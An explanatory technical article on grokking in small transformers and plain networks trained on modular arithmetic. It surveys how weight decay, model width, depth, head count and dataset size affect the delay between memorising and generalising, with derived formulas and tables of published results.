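# How model width, depth and head count affect grokking when weight decay is held fixed

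## What grokking is, and what width, depth and head count change in a model

Grokking is delayed generalisation in a neural network. The network first learns to answer every training example correctly while still failing on examples it has not seen. Much later, sometimes after a thousand times as many training steps, it starts answering the unseen examples correctly too. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first reported the effect in *Grokking*. They trained small transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, to complete tables of arithmetic.

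Researchers often name weight decay, which pulls every weight in the network towards zero at each training step, as the cause of grokking. If weight decay alone determined whether and when a network generalises, two networks of different shapes trained with the same decay should either both generalise after similar waits or both fail to. Experimenters can test this by keeping the decay fixed and changing the network's width, depth or number of attention heads.

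### The task and some typical runs

Modular arithmetic is arithmetic on a clock face with p hours, where p is usually a prime number. With p = 97, the sum 90 + 10 gives 3, because the count returns to 0 after 96. The two numbers being added, a and b, each run from 0 to p − 1, so the addition table has p² entries, or 9,409 for p = 97. Division leaves out b = 0, so its table has p(p − 1) entries, or 9,312. The network trains on a random part of the table and is tested on the rest. Power and colleagues compare filling in the missing entries to solving a Sudoku.

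The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, and nothing in the input marks 5 as the successor of 4. It can memorise the training entries one by one, which does almost nothing to help with the missing entries, or it can learn a rule that produces the whole table. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, analysed a network that had learned addition and found that it used such a rule, placing the numbers around circles and adding them by rotation.

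Power and colleagues' main example is division modulo 97, with half of the table used for training. Training accuracy came close to 100% within 1,000 steps (a step is one update of the weights). Test accuracy hardly moved until step 100,000 and took close to a million steps to catch up. Test loss, a measure of error that also penalises misplaced confidence, rose from about step 100 to step 100,000, which would have been a good reason to stop training.

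Power and colleagues used no weight decay in that run, to emphasise how late generalisation can begin. Most of their other experiments used a weight decay of 1. Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, also got grokking without any regularisation, using a plain two-layer network trained with ordinary gradient descent. So grokking doesn't require weight decay in every set-up, though decay may still affect the timing.

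Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 pairs and a weight decay of 1. Training accuracy quickly reached 100%, and test accuracy rose to nearly the same level after around 10,000 steps. That is about a hundredth of the wait in the division example, but the two runs also differ in operation, depth and share of data, so the difference cannot all be attributed to decay.

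Networks without attention show the same pattern. Manir and Rupa (2026), in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, trained a plain network with two hidden layers on a fifth of the addition table modulo 97. It fitted the training set by step 1,000 and passed 99% on the test set at step 33,000. Between those steps, test accuracy stayed at about 20%, well above the 1% expected from random guessing among 97 answers, though they describe it as near chance. This is probably because the network first adds the vectors for a and b, so 3 + 5 and 5 + 3 are the same input. About a fifth of the test pairs appear in the training set in reverse order, and a network that has only memorised the training set gets those right.

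The share of the table used for training strongly affects how long a model takes to generalise. On a table of permutations, Power and colleagues found that, with 25–30% of the data used for training, removing one more percentage point lengthened the median time to generalise by 40–50%. With larger training sets, the two accuracy curves rose more or less together. Manir and Rupa picked 20% because their models generalised without the characteristic wait at larger fractions. Two models compared at equal weight decay should therefore also have the same p and training share.

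### Generalisation delay and the five outcomes of a run

The generalisation delay is the time between reaching a high training accuracy and reaching a high test accuracy. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, write it as

delay = max(0, E_val − E_train),

where E_train is the first epoch with training accuracy of at least 99% and E_val the first with test accuracy of at least 98%. An epoch is one pass through the training set. A delay of zero means immediate generalisation, and a model that generalises immediately has not grokked. "Does it grok?" and "does it generalise?" are different questions, and a change to the model can turn the answer to the first from yes to no while leaving the second at yes.

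In *Towards Understanding Grokking*, Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022) sorted training runs into four phases: comprehension, grokking, memorization and confusion. In *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers*, Verma (2026) describes a fifth outcome, collapse, a failure in which all the attention heads of a transformer end up with identical patterns. He saw it at a weight decay of 10, and at a weight decay of 1 in a model with 85 million parameters.

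| Outcome | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Delay | Phase in Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | Low | Low | Undefined | Confusion |
| Immediate generalisation | High | High, no later than training accuracy | Zero | Comprehension |
| Grokking | High | High, but later | Positive | Grokking |
| Memorisation only | High | Low when training stops | Unknown | Memorization |
| Collapse | Low, with identical heads | Low | Undefined | None |

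On accuracy alone, collapse looks like no learning. Telling them apart takes a look at the model's insides.

Papers differ on where immediate generalisation ends and grokking begins. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) counts a run as comprehension if test accuracy is already at least 50% when training accuracy first reaches 95%, and both end at 95% or more. Song and Ye count any positive delay as grokking. A run with 60% test accuracy when training accuracy reached 95%, which then took thousands more steps to finish generalising, would be comprehension under the first rule and grokking under the second. For three of Song and Ye's narrower models at p = 97, the shortest delay among ten runs was between two and five epochs, and they class all three as consistently grokking. Manir and Rupa use the same term for a delay of 32,000 steps.

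The border also depends on how the experimenter measures training accuracy. Song and Ye measure it during each epoch with dropout active, so some of the network's units are randomly switched off. When they instead measured it after each epoch with dropout off, the measured fitting time for networks learning random labels was two to fourteen times shorter. An earlier fitting time means a longer delay, so some of the delays they report as zero might be small but positive if measured this way.

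Whether a run counts as grokking or only as memorisation depends on the training budget, the number of steps or epochs after which the experimenter stops. Power and colleagues normally stopped at 100,000 steps. If they had done so with their division example, they would have recorded a network that memorised and never generalised. Manir and Rupa label runs that don't generalise within the budget "did not grok" and leave them out of their average delays, which makes the averages look better than the full set of runs. In their standard set-up, they trained five networks that differed only in the random seed. Four grokked, with delays of 20,000, 26,000, 32,000 and 210,000 steps, and the fifth did not grok within the budget of 400,000 steps.

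A model can also lose its ability to generalise later in training. Verma kept 20 runs going for 20,000 epochs at four levels of weight decay, and four of the runs did so. The outcomes in the table therefore describe each run only at the time it was measured.

### What it means to hold weight decay fixed

Most of these experiments use AdamW, an optimiser that Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, introduced. Its parent, Adam, divides each weight's gradient by a running measure of that gradient's size. If the pull towards zero enters through the gradient, Adam divides the pull as well, and weights with large gradients feel less of it. AdamW applies the pull separately, so that every weight shrinks by the same proportion. In the form that Wang and Aitchison (2024), in *How to set AdamW's weight decay*, give, each step changes a weight w as follows:

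w ← (1 − ηλ)w − η · m̂ / (√v̂ + ε)

Here η is the learning rate, λ the weight decay, m̂ a running average of the gradient, v̂ a running average of its square, and ε a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The first term is the decay and the second is the gradient step.

With the common settings η = 0.001 and λ = 1, weight decay shrinks each weight by 0.1% per step. Without gradient updates, 37% of a weight would remain after 1,000 steps and less than 1% after 5,000. The time constant is 1/(ηλ), which is 1,000 steps here and would be 10,000 at λ = 0.1. Wang and Aitchison show that the formula makes each weight a running average of its recent updates, reaching back roughly one time constant. The network that Nanda and colleagues trained used the same settings and generalised after about 10,000 steps, or ten time constants.

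Weight decay shrinks the weights at each step by an amount that depends on the product ηλ, so fixing λ alone does not fix the decay. A common recipe for training wider networks halves the learning rate when the width doubles. Wang and Aitchison point out that if λ is unchanged, this doubles the time constant. A fair test of width needs to hold both η and λ fixed, or at least their product.

The original AdamW paper defines the shrinkage per step as λ, without the factor η, so λ = 1 would erase every weight at every step. *AdamW* in PyTorch, a widely used software library, multiplies λ by the learning rate, and the value of 1 in the grokking literature makes sense only under that convention. Values of λ also do not carry over between optimisers. Manir and Rupa use 1 for transformers with AdamW but 0.002 for plain networks with stochastic gradient descent, a simpler optimiser.

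Comparisons between papers can also go wrong if they mix steps and epochs. Nanda and colleagues use the whole training set in every step, so a time constant of 1,000 steps lasts 1,000 epochs. Song and Ye use batches of 512 examples, which at p = 97 makes ten steps per epoch, so the same time constant lasts only 100 epochs.

### Width, depth and heads

A transformer represents each token, or input symbol, as a vector of numbers. The length of this vector is the width, d. The model passes the vectors through a stack of identically built layers, and the number of layers is the depth, L. In each layer, attention moves information between tokens, for instance from a and b to the position where the answer must appear. A small feed-forward network then processes each token's vector separately.

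An attention layer runs several heads in parallel. Each head projects the token vectors down to a shorter length, computes how much each token should draw on the others, and outputs the corresponding mixture. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced the transformer, splits the width d equally among H heads, so each head works with d/H numbers per token. The original model had 8 heads of size 64. At a width of 128, four heads get 32 numbers each, and 64 heads would get two each. At a fixed width, adding heads gives the layer more separate attention patterns but leaves fewer numbers for computing each one.

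A plain multilayer network has no heads. Manir and Rupa's network adds the vectors for a and b and passes the sum through a series of layers, each of which multiplies its input by a matrix and applies a simple nonlinear function. Width is the number of units per layer, and depth is the number of layers. Gromov's network is simpler, with a single hidden layer of N units and 3Np parameters in total.

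Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, give a rough rule for the number of parameters in a standard transformer:

P ≈ 12Ld²

In each layer of a transformer of width d, attention has three matrices that feed the heads and one that recombines their outputs, each with d² entries. The feed-forward part usually has a hidden layer of 4d units, so its two matrices have 4d² entries each. The total is 4d² + 8d² = 12d² entries per layer. The number of heads doesn't change this total, because H heads of size d/H need as many entries as one head of size d.

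By this rule, a four-layer model of width 128 has about 0.79 million parameters. Verma reports 0.82 million for a model of that shape, and the rule leaves out the token vectors and some smaller terms. Doubling the width to 256 quadruples the estimate to 3.15 million, while doubling the depth to eight layers doubles it to 1.57 million. Doubling the number of heads from 8 to 16 at the same width leaves the estimate almost unchanged.

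The constant 12 depends on the model's design. Song and Ye's feed-forward part has three matrices instead of two, which raises the count to 16d² per layer. Their two-layer models have exactly P = 32d² + (2p + 9)d parameters, where the second term comes mostly from the input and output tables for the p symbols. In very narrow models that term is a large share of the total, so doubling the width less than quadruples the parameters. At p = 97, going from width 10 to width 20 raises the total from 5,230 to 16,860, a factor of 3.2. Doubling the width of Gromov's plain network only doubles its parameters.

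Because of this arithmetic, changing a transformer's width or depth also changes its parameter count, while changing only its head count does not. Increasing the width with a fixed number of heads also makes each head larger. To vary depth without changing the parameter count, an experimenter has to change width in the opposite direction. For example, models with 16 layers at width 64, 4 layers at width 128 and 1 layer at width 256 all have 0.79 million parameters. Few grokking experiments do this. Verma's three main models increase in width and depth together, and the largest also has more heads, so its collapse at a weight decay of 1 is not enough to tell whether width, depth or head count was responsible.

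Kaplan and colleagues varied the depth, width and head count of language models trained on ordinary text while holding the number of parameters fixed. The loss changed by only a few per cent over a wide range of shapes. But those models had so much text that they showed almost no overfitting, and the delay in grokking can only be measured in a model that memorises first. The result may therefore not hold for a small network trained repeatedly on the same few thousand sums.

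For any change of width, depth or head count at a fixed weight decay, we need to find out whether the model generalises within its training budget, whether it does so after a delay, and how long the delay is.

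## The view that weight decay decides whether and when a model generalises

A network with more weights than it needs can fit the same training set with many weight settings, some of which memorise the answers while others compute the rule. Researchers who see weight decay as the deciding factor hold that the generalising settings have smaller weights, and that decay moves the network towards them once it has memorised the training set. The size of the weights is usually measured by their norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. If these researchers are right, a network without decay should stay at the first fit it finds, and the delay between memorising and generalising in a network with decay should depend on how fast the weights shrink.

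### Training and test loss at different norms

Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) gave an early version of this account in *Omnigrok*. They trained networks at many fixed weight norms, rescaling the weights to the chosen norm after every step, and recorded the final training and test loss. Plotted against the norm, training loss is L-shaped. It is high at small norms, where the network cannot fit the data, and flat near zero at larger ones. Test loss is U-shaped, with its lowest point at a norm wc. Above wc, many weight settings fit the training examples, and most of them generalise badly.

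A network whose weight norm starts well above wc soon finds nearby weights that fit the training data. The gradient of the training loss is then almost zero, so only regularisation still moves the weights. Weight decay shrinks their norm towards wc, and test accuracy rises when the norm reaches it. A network that starts below wc fits the training data and generalises at about the same time.

They tested this on a small network that had to learn to imitate another network of the same shape from 100 examples. With starting weights at twice the standard size, the network never generalised without weight decay, generalised late with a decay of 0.03, and generalised sooner with a decay of 1. Between those two values, the time to fit the training set did not change, and the time to generalise was inversely proportional to the decay. With starting weights at half the standard size, the network generalised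 quickly even without decay.

Networks trained on modular arithmetic grok from ordinary starting weights. Their weight norm rises during memorisation and later falls below its starting value as they generalise. When Liu, Michaud and Tegmark held the norm at a small value throughout training, the delay between memorisation and generalisation almost disappeared. This is better evidence that the norm affects the delay than the rise and fall alone, because they changed the norm directly.

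### Why a rule needs less norm than a list

The two curves do not explain why generalising solutions should have smaller norms. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) proposed a reason in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*. They use "circuit" to mean a mechanism inside the network that computes answers, and they call a circuit efficient if it produces large logits from a small norm. Logits are the scores a network gives the possible answers before turning them into probabilities.

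Even after a network gets every training example right, larger logits reduce the training loss further, because they make the answers more confident. Larger logits normally require larger weights, which weight decay shrinks. These two effects balance at a higher strength for an efficient circuit, which produces larger logits from the same weight norm, than for an inefficient one. If the memorising circuit forms first but the generalising circuit is more efficient, training gradually shifts weight norm from the memorising circuit to the generalising one, and test accuracy rises late.

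One toy model has two fixed lookup tables, one correct on all examples and the other correct only on the training examples, and training adjusts the strength of each. The model grokked when the generalising table was more efficient than the other but slower to learn. When the generalising table was less efficient, test loss never fell. When both tables were learned at the same speed, the model generalised without a delay.

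The difference in efficiency depends on the size of the training set. A memorising circuit has to store every extra example, while a circuit that has learned the rule can handle new examples without storing them. Measurements on one-layer transformers were consistent with this. As the training set grew, networks trained on random labels needed more norm to produce logits of a given size, but networks that had learned the rule did not. The two circuits should therefore be equally efficient at some critical dataset size. Near that size, at least 6 of 200 runs ended in what Varma and colleagues call semi-grokking, a late rise to middling test accuracy.

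According to this theory, the critical size should not depend on the strength of the decay, as long as there is some. To test this, networks were trained on the whole addition table modulo 113, then trained further on only part of it. When that part was below a certain size, test accuracy dropped to nearly zero, and the curves for different decay strengths almost coincided. So the amount of data determines which circuit the network ends up using, and the strength of the decay can only affect how long that takes.

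### The delay law

Once the network has memorised and the gradient is close to zero, only the decay term of the update remains:

w ← (1 − ηλ)w

If the norm is w0 after memorising, it is w0(1 − ηλ)^t after t further steps, or about w0·e^(−ηλt). Setting this equal to wc, the norm at which the model generalises, and solving for t gives the delay:

t ≈ ln(w0/wc) / (ηλ)

Liu, Michaud and Tegmark derived the same formula with a single decay rate in place of ηλ. It applies only when w0 is larger than wc, the training loss is negligible after memorisation, and decay is the only regulariser and is too weak to shrink the weights to nothing. Halving either the decay or the learning rate doubles the delay. The norms matter much less because they enter through a logarithm, so a hundredfold fall in norm takes only twice as long as a tenfold fall.

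In *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) trained one-layer transformers on half of the addition table modulo 97 with η = 0.001 and λ = 1. In one run, the norm fell from about 62 at memorisation to about 25 after generalisation. The law gives a delay of ln(62/25)/0.001, or roughly 900 steps, and the observed delay was 1,000. Ten such runs had an average delay of 1,000 steps with a standard deviation of 186. Over 293 runs on three tasks, the delay was close to inversely proportional to both λ and η. On one of the tasks, sparse parity, the norm grew during training, and all 15 runs generalised without a delay.

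AdamW does not strictly meet the conditions of the law. Because it rescales the gradients, its steps stay fairly large even when the gradient is tiny, and the norm falls more slowly than decay alone would make it fall. In a second paper, Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay*, correct for this with a constant κ:

t ≈ ln(w0/wc) / (κηλ)

For one-layer transformers they measured κ ≈ 0.24, so the norm shrank at about a quarter of the expected rate. The value depends on the fitting method. Their earlier paper fitted a curve that levels off at a floor, and its rate corresponds to κ ≈ 0.7. Still, after setting κ and wc from a single combination of η, λ and p, they predicted delays spanning a 41-fold range in 26 other runs with a mean error of 17.7%. Runs that differed only in their random seed varied by about 20%.

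At the moment of memorisation, they also switched the decay off in three runs and held the norm fixed in three others. None of these six runs generalised, while all three ordinary runs did. This is the most direct evidence that decay causes the transition in this set-up.

A smaller norm is not enough, however. In the runs that generalised, the direction of the weight vector had turned by about 47 degrees since memorisation, compared with about 12 degrees in the six that failed. In another three runs, the researchers shrank all the weights by 10% at memorisation. With their fitted κ, the law implies that this would shorten the delay by about 420 steps. The median delay instead rose by 80 steps, with a 95% confidence interval from −353 to +419. Three runs are too few to be conclusive, but the result is consistent with a process in which the change of direction takes up most of the delay.

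### Other regularisers

Weight decay is one of several penalties that can produce grokking. Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025), in *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, proved a theorem about gradient descent on g + λh, where g is the training loss and h is a penalty on the weights. For weight decay, h is the sum of squares. Other choices include the sum of absolute values, which favours weights that are exactly zero, and the nuclear norm, which favours matrices of low rank. After memorisation, the penalty gets close to its lowest possible value within a further

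Δt = D² / (ηλδ)

steps. Here D is the distance from the memorising weights to the nearest minimum of g + λh, and δ sets how close is close enough. The delay again scales as 1/(ηλ), whatever the penalty.

The theorem has four main assumptions:

- The learning rate and the penalty strength are both small.
- Near the starting weights, the gradient is large enough relative to the loss for training to reach almost zero loss without moving far.
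- At least one weight setting minimises both the training loss alone and the loss plus penalty.
- A low penalty goes together with good generalisation. Without this, Δt is only the time it takes to reach a low penalty.

Whether the last assumption holds depends on the task. When the right answer was a vector with few non-zero entries, training with weight decay produced a late drop in test error but did not recover the vector, because weights can be small without being sparse. Training with a penalty on the sum of the weights' absolute values did recover it.

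A plain network trained on 40% of the addition table modulo 97 grokked with each of the three penalties, and the delay was longer when ηλ was smaller. When the penalty was the sum of absolute values, the ordinary norm rose while the network generalised. A falling norm therefore accompanies generalisation under weight decay, but other regularisers can produce generalisation without one. Notsawo and colleagues also found that extra depth can sometimes replace the explicit penalty. Their theorem does not cover AdamW, so for most transformer experiments the 1/(ηλ) rule is supported only by measurements.

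### What happens when only the decay changes

Verma ran the largest of these sweeps, training a transformer with four layers, eight heads and width 128 on half of the addition table modulo 97. The sweep had 210 runs across 13 values of λ. He estimated the critical weight decay λc, at which half of the runs grok within the budget, at 0.0158 (95% confidence interval 0.0109 to 0.0200). Between λ = 0.1 and λ = 2, about 90–100% of runs grokked, and the time to grok fell from 1,090 epochs to 83 as λ increased. At λ = 10 the model collapsed.

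A 20-fold increase in decay shortened the time about 13-fold, somewhat less than the delay law implies. This may be partly because he measured time from the start of training, which includes the time to memorise.

The critical value is also partly a product of the budget. Verma reasons that a run groks if its norm completes 99% of its fall before training stops. For a budget of T epochs this gives

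λc ≈ ln(100) / (ηcT)

where c is a constant fitted to the measured fall of the norm. With c = 18.6, from a single run, and T = 20,000, the result is 0.0124, inside the measured interval. If the run only has to complete 95% of the fall, the result is 0.0081, which is outside it. Across five seeds, c ranged from 8.1 to 19.2. The formula is therefore a rough consistency check, but its main implication is plausible: doubling the budget should halve the decay needed.

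Manir and Rupa varied weight decay in two kinds of network, both of width 512, using a fifth of the same addition table. The plain network had four layers and used stochastic gradient descent, and the transformer had one layer and used AdamW. They ran three seeds at each weight decay value for up to 400,000 steps. If the delay is inversely proportional to λ, the last column should be constant within each network.

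| Network | λ | Runs that grokked | Mean delay (steps) | λ × delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.00001 | 0 of 3 | – | – |
| Plain | 0.00005 | 1 of 3 | 388,000 | 19 |
| Plain | 0.0001 | 3 of 3 | 220,000 | 22 |
| Plain | 0.0005 | 3 of 3 | 45,333 | 23 |
| Plain | 0.001 | 3 of 3 | 25,333 | 25 |
| Plain | 0.002 | 0 of 3, did not memorise | – | – |
| Transformer | 0.01 | 0 of 3 | – | – |
| Transformer | 0.1 | 3 of 3 | 202,667 | 20,300 |
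| Transformer | 0.5 | 3 of 3 | 35,333 | 17,700 |
| Transformer | 1 | 3 of 3 | 44,000 | 44,000 |
| Transformer | 2 | 3 of 3 | 65,333 | 131,000 |
| Transformer | 5 | 3 of 3 | 24,000 | 120,000 |

The plain network follows the law closely over a 20-fold range. The law also accounts for the failures at λ = 0.00001, where the expected delay is about two million steps, five times the budget. But doubling the decay from its best value, 0.001, stopped the network from memorising at all.

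The transformer follows the law only up to λ = 0.5. Beyond that, stronger decay did not consistently speed up generalisation, and larger sets of five runs at λ = 1 and at λ = 5 both averaged 50,800 steps. The delays are also much longer than the law predicts. In one run at λ = 1, the norm fell by a factor of five between the start of training and generalisation, so the law predicts a delay of about 1,600 steps, but the observed delay was 58,000. Even if the norm had first risen tenfold during memorisation and κ were 0.24, the law would predict only about 16,000.

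The most likely reason is the amount of data. Truong and colleagues trained on half of the table and Manir and Rupa on a fifth, and a smaller share considerably lengthens the delay before the model generalises. In the delay law, the training share can affect the delay only through w0 and wc. With so few examples, the transformer's weights probably finish shrinking early, and most of the delay comes from some other process that stronger weight decay does not speed up.

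### A common norm at generalisation

If wc were the same for different networks, the law could be used to compare them. Manir and Rupa looked for a shared value by recording the root-mean-square weight, which is the norm divided by the square root of the number of weights. Five networks of width 512, including both plain networks and transformers, generalised at an average root-mean-square weight of 0.0219, with a standard deviation of 0.0032. Their delays ranged from 12,000 to 180,000 steps. Manir and Rupa conclude that width sets the threshold, while the other design choices affect how quickly a network reaches it.

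This close agreement rests on one run per configuration. In all of these runs the norm fell quickly to a low plateau, and the network generalised near the bottom of the fall. A network that stays on a plateau for a long time will have roughly the same norm whenever it generalises, so the shared value doesn't show that reaching it triggers generalisation. The sixth network, with two layers and width 256, generalised at 0.0695, about three times the shared value.

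Two of the plain networks had the same weight decay, 0.0005, and differed only in their activation function, the nonlinear function applied in each layer. They generalised at almost the same norm, 0.0236 with GELU and 0.0219 with ReLU. Using ReLU instead of GELU more than tripled the delay, from 54,000 steps to 180,000.

### Three claims that need separate tests

"Weight decay drives grokking" can mean at least three things:

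1. A model needs weight decay to generalise after memorising.
2. Within one architecture, the strength of the decay sets how long generalisation takes.
3. The same decay gives the same result in any architecture.

Weight decay is not always necessary for grokking, since Power and colleagues and Gromov observed grokking without it. Varma and colleagues call such cases the biggest limitation of their explanation. They suggest that gradient descent itself has a similar, weaker regularising effect, and that the speed of the transition depends on the sum of this effect and the decay. That would explain why grokking is usually slower without decay, but it also makes the theory harder to refute unless someone measures the effect of gradient descent independently. Verma claims only that decay controls the outcome in the transformers he trained, not that it is necessary.

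The claim about timing has the best support. It holds over wide ranges of λ in four sets of experiments, but the transformer trained on a fifth of the table shows that it can fail once weight decay is no longer the slowest part of the process.

The claim about different architectures doesn't follow from the other two. Even if the delay law were exact, w0, wc and κ could all change with the shape of the model. Truong and colleagues measured κ at 0.24 for a one-layer transformer and 0.21 for a plain network, but at 0.37 and 0.18 for two versions of a two-layer transformer. With the same weight decay and norms, the delay would be about twice as long for one two-layer version as for the other.

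Rohin Shah, who led the work on circuit efficiency with Varma, has made a weaker prediction than the claim that the result is the same in any architecture. When a reader asked about models with more parameters, he said the team had not investigated this, but that he would "pretty strongly predict" mostly no major qualitative changes, except that semi-grokking might not occur in some models. He did expect numbers such as the critical dataset size or the time needed to learn the generalising circuit to change. A larger model that takes three times as long to grok at the same weight decay would fit his prediction but contradict the stronger claim. A larger model that generalises immediately, or never, would count against both.

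## The view that model size decides, through competing speeds of memorising and generalising

If a network memorises its training examples faster than it learns the rule, it fits the training set first and generalises after a delay, which is called grokking. If it learns the rule faster, training and test accuracy rise together. Some researchers hold that model size decides which happens, because both processes speed up in larger models but memorising speeds up more. On this view, two models with the same weight decay can behave differently because one has more parameters.

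### From critical dataset size to a map of model sizes

The idea was first used to explain the effect of dataset size. In the theory of Varma and colleagues, weight decay favours memorising below a critical dataset size and learning the rule above it. For addition modulo 113, they put this size somewhat below 1,500 of the 12,769 possible pairs. If a network that has generalised is trained further on too few examples, it returns to memorising, which they call ungrokking. They did not study how the critical size changes with model size.

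In *Unifying Grokking and Double Descent*, Davies, Langosco and Krueger (2023) proposed that making a model larger has much the same effect as training it for longer. They described training as the learning of several patterns at different speeds. The model first learns quick heuristics, such as that 0 divided by anything is 0. It then memorises examples, and eventually replaces them with a slower pattern that generalises well.

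To test this, Davies and colleagues trained two-layer transformers of many widths on division modulo 97 and compared them after 400,000 steps. As the width increased, test loss fell, then rose sharply around the width at which the models could fit the training set, and then fell again. They call this model-wise grokking. Their weight decay was only 0.00001, with a learning rate of 0.001, so decay alone would have shrunk the weights by 0.4% over the whole run. Decay is therefore unlikely to explain the differences between widths.

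Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities*, combined the two ideas. They trained one-layer transformers with four heads on addition modulo 113, changing the width and the number of training pairs. A model of width 32 needed about 4,000 pairs to reach near-perfect test accuracy, while a model of width 64 needed about 3,000. They also gave every pair in the table a random label and measured how many labels each model could learn. Wider models learned more of them. So as models grow, the critical dataset size falls and the number of examples they can memorise rises. Plotted against model size, the two curves cross and divide the plane into four zones:

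| Zone | Size of the training set | What the model does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progression | More than the model can memorise | Memorises a part, then starts to generalise while training accuracy is still rising | Width 8, 3,000 pairs |
| Ungrokking | Small enough to memorise, below the critical size | Memorises everything and does not generalise | Width 32, 2,600 pairs |
| Semi-grokking | Close to the critical size | Generalises late and only partly | Width 32, 3,000 pairs |
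| Grokking | Small enough to memorise, above the critical size | Generalises late and almost perfectly | Width 64, 3,000 pairs |

The map explains why a wider model can be worse than a narrower one. With 2,600 training pairs, increasing the width took the models through the ungrokking zone, so test accuracy first rose, then dropped to zero between widths 24 and 40, and then rose again. With 4,000 or 5,000 pairs, the models skipped that zone and accuracy rose steadily. Huang and colleagues also predicted that a harder rule would need more data and make the dip deeper. With 3,000 pairs, test accuracy at width 24 did fall to zero on the task (a + b)², but not on plain addition.

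Huang and colleagues estimated the critical size from test accuracy at the end of training, which is a weakness because some of the narrower models may just have needed more time. Their value for width 64 is at least twice the estimate by Varma and colleagues for the same task. The models differ, but Varma and colleagues also saw runs slightly above the critical size stay at middling accuracy for millions of epochs before generalising fully. The falling curve may therefore partly reflect how quickly models of different widths learn the rule, as well as which solution they eventually reach.

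### How much a model can memorise

The upper boundary of the map is a model's capacity. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured this in *How much do language models memorize?* by training transformers on random sequences, which leave nothing to generalise. The models stored about 3.6 bits per parameter. For models with one to eight layers and widths from 32 to 256, at full numerical precision, the figure stayed between 3.0 and 4.2. Capacity therefore depends mainly on the number of parameters and much less on how they are divided between width and depth.

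Song and Ye concluded that the speed of memorising matters in modular arithmetic, as well as whether the model has room to memorise. They found that models with far more capacity than they needed to store all the training answers still generalised immediately. Capacity alone would not predict this. Morris and colleagues found that models trained on ordinary text memorise until their capacity is full and then begin to generalise, which suggests that a model with enough room for the training answers would memorise first and generalise later, while a smaller one would have to learn the rule.

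### Definitions and fitted formulas

Song and Ye trained two-layer, one-head transformers on half of the division table, with λ = 1 and η = 0.001 throughout. In their main experiments they changed only the width and the prime p. They measure the complexity of a training set in bits:

K = n log₂ V

Here n is the number of training pairs and V = p + 2 is the number of symbols, including the division and equals signs. K is the space needed to list the answers if they were random, though the rule itself could take up far less.

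To measure capacity, they trained models of widths 10 to 22 on random labels and added up how much each model knew about them:

M = Σ (log₂ V + log₂ qᵢ)

where qᵢ is the probability the trained model gives to the correct label of example i. A model that guesses uniformly scores zero, and a model that is certain of every label scores K. As the dataset grew, M reached a maximum, and this maximum rose by about 0.785 bits for each additional parameter (95% interval 0.766 to 0.825). The capacity fraction is the share of a model's capacity that the training set would fill:

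f = K / (0.785P)

Capacity in this sense also depends on how the model is trained. An earlier version of the paper, titled *Model Capacity Determines Grokking through Competing Memorisation and Generalisation Speeds*, reports 2.16 bits per parameter without dropout. The lower figure comes from training with a dropout of 0.2, as in the paper's other runs.

The memorisation time T_mem is the number of epochs a model needs to reach 99% training accuracy on n random examples. The generalisation time T_gen is the number of epochs it needs to reach 99% test accuracy on the real task. Song and Ye averaged each over up to ten seeds and fitted two formulas:

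T_mem = B · exp(γf), with γ ≈ 15.47

T_gen = A · p^a · P^(−b), with a ≈ −0.45 and b ≈ 1.109

The point where the two times are equal depends on A and B only through their ratio, which is about 270 million when calculated from the other fitted constants.

Doubling the number of parameters cuts the generalisation time to a little under half, whatever the size of the model. The effect on memorisation time depends on how full the model is (f). A doubling that lowers f from 0.5 to 0.25 makes memorising almost 50 times faster, but one that lowers it from 0.1 to 0.05 makes memorising only about twice as fast.

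At a fixed model size, larger tables take more steps to generalise, with the number growing roughly as p^1.55. The value of a is negative because training time is counted in epochs, and the number of steps in an epoch grows roughly as p².

Both formulas describe the model only by its parameter count. If they held for all transformers, width and depth would matter only because they change P, and the number of heads would not matter at all. The fit can't test this, because every model in it had two layers and one head.

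### Why the order of the two times matters

Suppose training accuracy reaches 99% as soon as the model has either memorised the examples or learned the rule. If it learns the rule first, test accuracy rises at the same time and the delay is zero. If it memorises first, test accuracy stays low until the model has learned the rule as well. The delay would then be roughly

delay ≈ max(0, T_gen − T_mem)

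A model may have plenty of room to memorise and still show no delay, because it finds the rule before it has finished memorising.

This is compatible with the theory of circuit efficiency. In the toy model with two lookup tables, the delay also disappeared when the network learned both tables at the same speed. Efficiency would determine which solution the network ends up with, and the speeds of memorising and generalising would determine whether it memorises first. Song and Ye's formulas don't explain what makes a network give up a memorised solution, so weight decay could still cause that step.

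### The case p = 97

Half of the division table modulo 97 has 97 × 96 / 2 = 4,656 pairs. With 99 symbols, K = 4,656 × log₂ 99 ≈ 30,900 bits. At 0.785 bits per parameter, capacity matches the data at about 39,300 parameters. The formula P = 32d² + (2p + 9)d gives 39,264 parameters for a model of width 32.

The ratio of the two times is

T_mem / T_gen = (B/A) · p^(−a) · P^b · exp(γf)

For p = 97, the constants above give these values:

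| Width | Parameters | Capacity fraction f | T_mem / T_gen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 39,264 | 1.00 | about 19,000 |
| 48 | 83,472 | 0.47 | 12 |
| 64 | 144,064 | 0.27 | 1.04 |
| 65 | 148,395 | 0.26 | 0.95 |
| 96 | 314,400 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| 128 | 550,272 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| 256 | 2,149,120 | 0.02 | 0.41 |

The curves cross at about 146,000 parameters, between widths 64 and 65, which is almost four times the size at which the model first has enough capacity to memorise the training set. At width 48 the training set would fill less than half of the model's capacity, but memorising would still take 12 times as long as learning the rule. The formulas therefore predict immediate generalisation at width 48 and grokking at width 96.

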